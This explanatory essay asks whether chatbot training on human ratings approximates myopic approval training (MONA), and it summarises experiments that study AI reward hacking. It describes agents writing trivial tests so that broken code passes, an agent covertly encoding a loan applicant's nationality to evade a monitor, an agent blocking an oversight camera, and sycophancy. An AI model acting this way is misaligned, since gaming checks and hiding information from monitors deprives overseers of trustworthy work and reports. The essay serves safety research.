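# Chatbot training from human ratings as a test of myopic approval training

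## How human ratings train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from its beginnings in 2017 to ChatGPT and treats it as one part of the training that now turns a text predictor into an assistant. A rater compares two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without waiting to see what the answer leads to, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely.

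That last feature brings RLHF close to myopic approval training, a proposal from AI safety research. The proposal would reward an AI system for each step according to how much a human approves of that step, and never for its later consequences. RLHF is the closest method anyone has tried at scale, so its record is evidence about the proposal. The strength of that evidence depends on what the raters judge and how strongly the training optimizes for their ratings.

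### What a base model does with a question

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers give it a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it until it gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. By combining these predictions, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability is called a policy. The base model is the language model before training on ratings begins.

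Predicting text is different from helping the person who typed the prompt. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike said the model guesses at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. On such a page, one explanation for children may well appear alongside others.

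Users could often get a proper answer out of GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt, such as one that opened with a few examples of good behaviour, so the model did not necessarily lack the ability to answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes training on ratings as a way to "unlock" abilities that the base model already had. This training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, which limits how much it could add to what the model had already learned.

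The standard recipe starts by showing the model good examples to imitate. This helps, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains why imitation falls short. Imitation training doesn't penalize important errors, such as inventing a fact, more than trivial ones, such as picking the wrong one of two synonyms, because both are just failures to match the example. The model also has to put some probability on everything in the examples, including the sloppy ones.

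### Demonstrations, then comparisons

The best-known early run of the full recipe produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI made the default on its paid service in January 2022. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some submitted by customers and others made up by the contractors. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

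After a single pass through the demonstrations, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. The researchers still trained it for 16 passes, because raters preferred the results of longer training. Raters' preferences had diverged from accuracy at imitation, which hints at why a further training stage might help.

In the next stage, the model wrote four to nine answers to each prompt and the contractors ranked them. Ranking saves labour because an ordering of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and an ordering of nine contains 36. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

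Pairs of contractors who produced the training data agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same rate of agreement among researchers judging summaries, which suggests that carelessness among the contractors doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Some of it probably arises because people want different things from an answer. The next step has to turn these conflicting judgments into a single number.

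### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, far more scores than people could supply. Developers therefore use a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number. They train it on the human choices to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

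P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the rewards gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If three in four raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69 per choice. A gap of 2 gives 0.63, with a lower loss for the three raters who chose A but a much higher one for the rater who chose B. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is ln 3.

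Only the differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding ten to every reward leaves every prediction the same. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore shift all their rewards by a constant so that the human-written summaries in their data had an average reward of zero.

The size of a gap measures how lopsided the raters' choices are, which need not reflect how much better one answer is. Suppose answer B contains a dangerous error, and three raters in four notice it and choose A, while the fourth chooses B. A then leads by ln 3, about 1.1. If two answers differ only in a trivial point of tone, but 99 raters in 100 have the same taste, the favourite leads by ln 99, about 4.6. The formula also gives the same gap whether a quarter of the raters firmly prefer B or every rater wavers and picks B one time in four.

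(Real pairs rarely get anything like a hundred raters. The reward model pools judgements over many thousands of pairs, and this pooling is what allows it to score answers that nobody has looked at.)

### Pushing towards the reward, but not too far

The last stage of training needs no new human judgements. The policy starts as the model that imitated the demonstrations. It receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets a score from the reward model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then raises the probability of answers that score well. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train again, though most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of answers from models that had only imitated demonstrations.

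With nothing to hold it back, this process would move the policy towards whatever text happens to get the highest score, including strange text unlike anything the raters ever saw. So the objective has a second term:

maximise: expected reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. It is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the base model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call β the tilt strength. A larger β weakens the penalty and strengthens the push towards reward. Many other writers, including Lambert and Stiennon et al., use β for the inverse, so in their papers a larger β means a weaker push.

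In practice, "base model" in this formula usually means the model already trained on demonstrations, since training on ratings starts there. Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty from that model, not from raw GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, where the policy might otherwise settle on one kind, and it keeps them close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

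If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would have a simple form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

policy(y | x) = base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal policy takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales. The proof is short. Substituting the formula into the objective turns the objective into (1/β) × [ln Z(x) − KL(policy ‖ ideal policy)]. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when the policy is the ideal one.

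Take answers A and B again, with a reward gap of ln 3, and suppose the base model found them equally likely. At β = 1 the factor e^(βr) is three times as large for A as for B, so training moves the pair from 50% and 50% to 75% and 25%. Setting the reward of B to zero shows the trade-off:

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL from base model | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
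| 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

More of A always brings more reward, but beyond 75% the extra reward no longer pays for the extra distance.

At β = 1 the policy matches the raters' three-to-one split, but this match depends on the equal start and on that value of β. With a stronger push, the policy gives the majority's answer more often. The ratio becomes nine to one at β = 2 and 81 to one at β = 4, where the policy almost never gives the answer that a quarter of raters preferred.

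The starting probabilities matter just as much. If the base model had given A only 1% and B the other 99%, the same reward gap at β = 1 would raise A to about 3%, and it would take a β of about 4.2 to make the two equally likely. An answer that the base model gives zero probability stays at zero under any β. This fits OpenAI's description of the method as unlocking what was already in the base model.

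The formula describes an ideal case, whereas real training adjusts the weights of one large network for all prompts at once. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms like PPO approximate the formula when they run close to convergence on a model flexible enough to represent it. The formula is still the best guide to which way ratings push a model.

### From clips of behaviour to single answers

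Before the method was applied to text, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. Having a person score everything the agent did would have been impractical, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, the researchers, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent. The contractors took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function to these choices and trained the agent on that function.

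The method worked well for simulated robots. With about 700 comparisons, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Results on Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level. The researchers thought this might be because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human choices did better than one trained on the true score with a standard algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

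These agents did look ahead, though. Training made them maximise the sum of predicted rewards over a period much longer than the two seconds the raters saw, so a move that looked poor in itself could still be worth making if it led to better moments later.

When Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, raters judged complete pieces of work. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and the training used 64,832 human comparisons. In an earlier attempt at the task, hired labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought rather poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgements, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting model's summary to the one the post's author had written. The figure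 was 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to whatever customers asked for, and raters clearly preferred the resulting answers to GPT-3's. They call their set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machine. The model gets a prompt, gives an answer and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Lambert likewise explains, in reinforcement learning terms, that there are no state transitions, meaning that the model's answer does not change what it faces next, and that each answer gets one reward.

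The ratings are "single-turn" because each one covers only the next reply. The term can mislead, since the prompt may hold a long conversation. For example, a user might ask why a program crashes, get a suggestion, report that it failed and ask again. The whole exchange can go into the prompt, and a rater comparing two possible replies can take all of it into account. The rater may also guess whether the program will run or the user will come back angry, but what actually happens afterwards doesn't affect the reward.

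The model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, and PPO treats each as a separate step. Stiennon and colleagues rewarded only the finished summary and did not discount the reward for the delay. Training can therefore reinforce an opening sentence for how it sets up the rest of the reply, but it does not reinforce a reply for its effect on the later conversation.

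## What myopic approval training is and what it predicts

Safety researchers were arguing for judging an AI system's steps one at a time well before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. In 2014 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on clips of robot behaviour, proposed what he called approval-directed agents. In his example a person, Hugh, oversees an AI called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano later reduced the rule to one line in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an entry on a reference website:

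choose the action a that maximises V(a),

where V(a) is how far the human operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action. The usual alternative is to write down a function that scores outcomes and build an agent that maximises that score.

The two designs can lead to different moves in chess. An agent that maximises its chance of winning plays the strongest move it can find, even if no one understands it, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh thinks is good. Christiano accepted that this limits the quality of Arthur's decisions to the ability of the weaker of Arthur and Hugh. The advantage is that Hugh only has to judge the actions in front of him, whereas a function over outcomes has to give the right score to every future the agent could bring about. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. A slightly wrong function over outcomes can produce an agent that works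 against its designers, whereas careless ratings from an apathetic Hugh would only make Arthur's work careless.

What Arthur does depends on how Hugh rates. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge, puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. To make Arthur take a detour, Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. If a needless detour earned 0.995, the detour would have a slightly higher expected rating than crossing. Christiano also saw a problem that turns out to matter a great deal for chatbots. Hugh may give high ratings to actions he misunderstands, and an agent that maximises his ratings may find those actions.

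### From a rule for acting to a rule for training

Approval-direction is a way for an agent to choose actions, but developers also need an objective to train it on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind supplied one in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They designed the objective to counter reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

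Reward hacking can take a single step or multiple steps. In single-step reward hacking, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for the high return, and none of which is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. For example, a coding agent that writes a program which only looks right has hacked its reward in a single step. If it first writes weak tests and then a bad program that passes them, the hack is multi-step because it needs both actions.

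Farquhar and colleagues regard the multi-step kind as much harder to catch. A longer sequence allows more tricks, and early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones. The agent may also reach situations that no overseer knows well. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) in an interview that people in such situations may trust the numerical score more and their own understanding less.

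To see what MONA changes, take a task of T steps and call the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first action to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T.

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A first action that earns nothing can still be the best choice if it raises the rewards that follow. Setting γ to zero leaves r₁ alone, which is myopic optimisation. By itself that would give the agent no reason to prepare for anything, such as collecting information before it writes a report. MONA therefore adds the overseer's approval of the first step, A₁, and maximises

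r₁ + A₁.

At the second step the agent maximises r₂ + A₂, and so on. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer judges in advance how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps that an overseer expects to be useful.

Training can give feedback on every step and still not be myopic. Lindner pointed out to Filan that developers who train reasoning models with "process supervision", which rewards individual steps, typically still optimise the sum of those rewards. An early step then gets credit for later rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

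### What each objective gives an agent reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem (Theorem 3.1) about the incentives that the two objectives create. They draw the possible effects of an action as a diagram of arrows, and say that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. By a criterion from earlier work, the agent has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to something that counts towards the score.

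Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on up to the last reward. Because all of those rewards count toward the score, the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step to the end. Under MONA, only the present reward and the present approval count. The action still affects later states and rewards, but these don't affect the score, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

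Under myopic approval training, an agent still has an incentive to control its present approval. The researchers note that it could gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. However, it can't gain under this objective by sacrificing approval now to make the overseer easier to fool later.

The theorem is about incentives, and the researchers say it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A step that looks good right away may happen to set up a hack, which the agent can then find by accident. They consider this far less dangerous than training that searches for such set-ups. Researchers disagree about whether myopic training yields a model that thinks only one step ahead.

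### Writing the tests, then passing them

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In each setting, both methods used the same rewards but differed in whether an early step got credit for later rewards. A language model or a computed function acted as the overseer, so no person rated anything.

The first setting imitates a developer who can't fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent for part of the checking. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, which the researchers trained on 649 small programming problems and evaluated on 500 others. Each problem took two steps.

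1. The agent reads a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, and writes ten tests. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. A second copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, grades the tests. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. The instructions to the grader don't mention whether the tests cover the problem.
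2. The agent sees the problem again, along with its own tests, and writes a program. Its reward is the share of the tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs than at the start. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning already wrote narrower tests, using only single words or the empty string. The MONA agent's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a lone space. Both agents made mistakes in their expected outputs.

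By about 500 steps the ordinary agent was hacking its reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training the ordinary agent settled on the even simpler hack of repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

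A made-up example shows why this happens. The researchers weighted test-writing a tenth as heavily as programming. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the agent's program passes 80% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 0.9 (0.1 + 0.8) with thorough tests and 1.1 (0.1 + 1.0) with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it pushes the agent neither way.

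Across ten training runs per method, the ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't drift towards trivial tests at the first step, since they earn as much as thorough ones and are shorter and easier to write. Lindner answered that the model doesn't start out writing such tests, and equal reward gives it no reason to begin. More importantly, he thought the grader probably had some bias towards comprehensive tests, even though its instructions covered only correctness and validity. The team never ran the experiment with a grader that cared about correctness alone. The result therefore supports only the claim that MONA works when the overseer at least mildly prefers the honest first step. The overseer doesn't have to understand the hack that the other first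 step would lead to. Lindner thinks this is a fair model of a human rater, who would find ten copies of one test odd.

The agent could also cheat within the second step, by writing a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected output. This needs no help from the first step, and MONA isn't meant to prevent it. Lindner said it sometimes happened, and that the penalty on long programs was there to deter it. The researchers think the penalty probably also strengthened the ordinary agent's hack. Returning the list unsorted takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which adds 0.016 to the reward.

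Gemini could already solve most problems of this sort, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways. Without it, ordinary reinforcement learning still led to the hack, and the MONA agent avoided the hack but learned nothing new.

### A hidden nationality and a blocked camera

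In the second setting, the same model decided whether to approve invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of the decisive facts. A monitor, again an unchanged copy of the model, scored the summary from 0 to 10 for any hint of the applicant's nationality, and the agent's reward fell by a tenth of that score. The agent then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the loan, earning +1 if its decision matched the one recorded as correct and −1 otherwise.

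The researchers had rigged the records so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, which matched the applicants' finances only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

Over five runs per method, the MONA agent's reward came close to 0.4. The ordinary agent's reward was well above 0.4, which should be impossible without using nationality, yet its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002. To test whether nationality was driving the decisions, the researchers swapped only the nationalities in the applications. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, its summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income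 ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when she was listed as English.

The revised version of the paper gives reason to doubt that the monitor taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned more reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The revision also includes a test of whether the hack needed two steps. When the researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model, the copy at first earned nearly as much reward as the agent, so a slanted summary was enough to sway a model that had learned no code. Later the agent earned more than the copy because it had learned to read its own hints better.

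Filan also suggested that a summary might reveal nationality by accident, and that even under MONA the agent would earn more reward in the second step by picking up on it. Lindner agreed that harder training might produce this. He added that an accidental leak is much more likely when the secret is a single either-or fact than when the agent has to pass on something complicated.

The third setting is a small grid, four squares by four in most runs, with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. The agent can block the camera's view with a box, which lets it get both boxes in and earn twice as much. The researchers computed the overseer's approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, and in some runs added random noise to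 imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

With fully myopic training and good approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, so that training took more future steps into account, the agent blocked the camera more often. The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task when the approval was noisy or absent. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was some horizon at which it did well and left the camera alone. The approval thus supplied much of the agent's competence, and the short horizon kept it from blocking the camera.

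To test whether MONA merely keeps the agent from discovering the trick, the researchers started one set of runs from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch. This is the cleanest evidence that the method changes what training rewards, but the setting is also the least realistic of the three, since the approval came from a policy that already had the right answer.

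The team tried a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could do better by taking turns winning at low prices. Ordinary reinforcement learning never produced stable collusion there, so the setting could not show whether MONA prevents it.

### Why the approval must not depend on results

An overseer who waits to see how the task turns out before judging a step would undo most of the protection, even if waiting led to a better judgment. If the approval depends on a later state, that state affects the agent's score, and the agent again has an incentive to control it.

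Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. They gave each summary to an unchanged copy of the model, had the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval of the summary. Training remained myopic, and the agent had no future self to coordinate with. It still learned to slant its summaries by nationality, because slanted summaries led the copy to make the rewarded decisions.

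A mathematical result in the paper supports the same conclusion. If the approval of each step equals the total later reward that the best possible policy would collect from there, MONA produces an optimal policy. That is desirable if the reward captures what people want, but if the reward is flawed, the policy that collects the most of it may be a hack. The approval for a step that sets up the hack would then include the reward the hack later collects.

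In practice approval can depend on results to a greater or lesser degree. The researchers list six ways of forming it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What can earn approval |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally from there | Steps that would help the overseer do the task |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Steps whose usefulness the overseer can see |
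| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting score | Also steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

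They expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have come up with. How much safety each row gives up is still an open question. Heath (2026) reproduced and extended the camera grid to study this question in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Filan observed that the risk comes from an overseer with partial insight, who correctly predicts a good-looking result but misses the bad route to it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve of the step that leads to it, and one who sees how the reward will come about can disapprove. Lindner accepted this but thought the partial-insight case less likely than the other two, except where the overseer relies on something like a prediction market.

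### Four predictions

If training on human ratings is a fair approximation of this method, the record of rating-trained chatbots should bear out four predictions.

1. Schemes that run over several steps should be rare. Training gives a reply no credit for approval that comes later in the conversation, so it doesn't teach a chatbot to answer vaguely today so that the user has to come back tomorrow, or to build up trust over ten replies in order to exploit it in the eleventh. One such case would not refute the prediction, since hacks can arise by accident. A regular pattern of replies that cost approval now and win it back later would count heavily against it.

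2. Single-step reward hacking should remain. Farquhar and colleagues state outright that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with, validates or flatters a user who needs correcting. The agreeable reply earns its approval on the spot, and no later step is involved. Chatbots may be especially prone to such hacks, because an answer can include the case for its own correctness. The researchers warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer approves it can make single-step hacking more likely. They do expect these hacks to be easier to detect and prevent than longer schemes, but they call this a pragmatic argument, and it requires steps small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately.

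3. Chatbots should become more useful, up to the limit of what raters can recognise as good. That limit can lie above what the raters could produce themselves. The researchers prove a version of this: if the approval of a step equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. Lindner's everyday example is supervising students, where he often sees at once that a research proposal is excellent although he would never have thought of it.

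4. Some good strategies should be lost because overseers don't understand them. The researchers accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that it would probably have ruled out surprises such as move 37, the baffling and brilliant move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. For a chatbot the equivalent is a correct answer that raters mark down because they can't see its merit. The ratings themselves would not reveal such a loss. To find it, researchers would need tasks whose results they can check independently, and models trained on those results for comparison.

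## How closely chatbot ratings match the idea

The researchers who proposed MONA think it is close to what chatbot developers already do. In 2025 they described RLHF as "myopic optimization of human approval", which they think avoids multi-step reward hacking and is safer than reinforcement learning on the results of whole tasks.

Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA can combine approval with a reward from the environment, such as the share of tests a program passes, whereas chatbot training on ratings uses only approval. In a variant they call M-step myopia, training counts the environment's rewards over the next M steps and relies on approval for everything after that. A large M gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and the fully myopic end is roughly RLHF.

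How much we can learn about myopic approval training from chatbots' track record depends on our assumptions about what counts as a step, where the reward comes from, how far ahead raters look, what kind of system the training produces, and what else went into the chatbots.

### One reply is one step, however long

The standard method is myopic from one reply to the next. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that the developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, treated each turn of a conversation as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, since a conversation is a sequence of turns.

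Training does reinforce words for their effect on later parts of the same reply, but Knox and colleagues count the whole reply as a single action, because the person receives only the whole reply. A reply is also one step under MONA's definition, since nobody reacts between one word and the next. A 3,000-word report is therefore one step, just as a one-word reply is, and training can reinforce the report's opening paragraph because it makes a weak conclusion look well supported.

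Farquhar and colleagues mention a turn of dialogue as a natural step size, but chatbot developers need not meet MONA's requirement that the overseer can evaluate each step accurately. A rater can check a short summary against the original post, but few raters could evaluate a long program accurately. Each step should also be too small, by a safe margin, to do unacceptable harm on its own.

Developers can also lengthen the horizon on purpose. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, collected comparisons of whole conversations, so that training could credit a reply for what it led to. In their example, a chatbot has too little information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better, but a rater has trouble knowing that without seeing how the user will react.

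In the main test, one language model taught another a school topic without knowing how its student preferred to learn, and a third model, Gemini Ultra, judged the lessons. When the teacher had 3 billion parameters, the judge preferred lessons from the version trained on whole conversations to those from the version trained on single replies 82% of the time. With a teacher about a quarter that size, it did so only 55% of the time. The result shows what a longer horizon can add, but because no people took part as students or raters, it doesn't show how much human users would gain.

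The longer horizon also restores the incentives that MONA removes. Shani and colleagues note that a seller's opening price may look too high on its own but pay off later as part of a strategy. That is ordinary bargaining, but the same training would reinforce an early lie that made the customer easier to persuade. *MUSIC* (2025) continued the work on reward models for multi-turn conversations, so a chatbot trained on ratings isn't always trained one reply at a time.

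### The reward is a prediction of approval

As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, the agent in chatbot training maximises a model of human judgement, not the judgement itself. Farquhar and colleagues list a learned model among the acceptable sources of approval for MONA. But every such model makes mistakes, and training favours answers that score well even when the high score is a mistake.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible answers. The base model gives A and B 49% each and C only 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, which could be a confident tone. Suppose C scores 1 on that feature and the others score 0. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. The ideal policy at tilt strength β, which multiplies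 each probability by e^(βr) and rescales, comes out as follows:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A developer who tested this reward model on the base model's answers would mostly see A and B, which it ranks correctly. Optimising moderately for the reward improves the answers, but optimising too strongly makes them worse than they were at the start, even as the average reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

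Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in the InstructGPT setting. Human labels for every condition would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

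The large model's score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

under reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on such things as the size of the reward model. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. There the score followed d × (a − b d), which peaks at a/(2b) and is back at the start at twice that distance. They had fitted this second formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

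Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The KL penalty helped less than its standard use suggests. It made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising it, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Later work suggests the pattern is general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites research reporting that over-optimisation persists even with fresh ratings of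 the improved policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data lets a developer push. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

In one analysis, the problem is like picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve using only noisy comparisons. More draws help, but by less and less. Once the strength of optimization, K, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, optimizing harder mostly exploits the reward model's errors. Extra data also helps little. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support means multiplying log M by four, which takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted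 for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

This study also used a reward model in place of human raters, this one with 70 billion parameters. A large reward model trained on human choices probably gives high scores to the answers raters prefer, so it may also give high scores to answers that would fool them. Both studies therefore measure how far training drifts from approval, but not how far approval is from quality.

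A bad chatbot answer can therefore have two causes. People may have approved of similar answers, which is a fault of approval as a training signal. Or the reward model may have wrongly predicted that they would approve, which is a fault of the approximation that better data or weaker optimization against the reward model could reduce. Showing the answer to raters helps distinguish the two. In both cases the hack needs only one step, so it doesn't contradict the claim that MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking.

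### How far ahead raters look

MONA relies on an overseer who looks ahead, and chatbot raters are given some encouragement to do the same. Shani and colleagues say that human raters of multi-turn data are commonly asked how a reply will affect the conversation as a whole. It is less clear whether raters can judge this well. Someone who can't run a program or look up a citation has to judge an answer by the impression it makes. *The Veto Variable* cites a survey by Casper and colleagues that describes the people who give feedback as inconsistent and not expert. Researchers also test whether reward models favor style, such as length and formatting, over substance, and the RM-Bench benchmark includes pairs of answers for this purpose.

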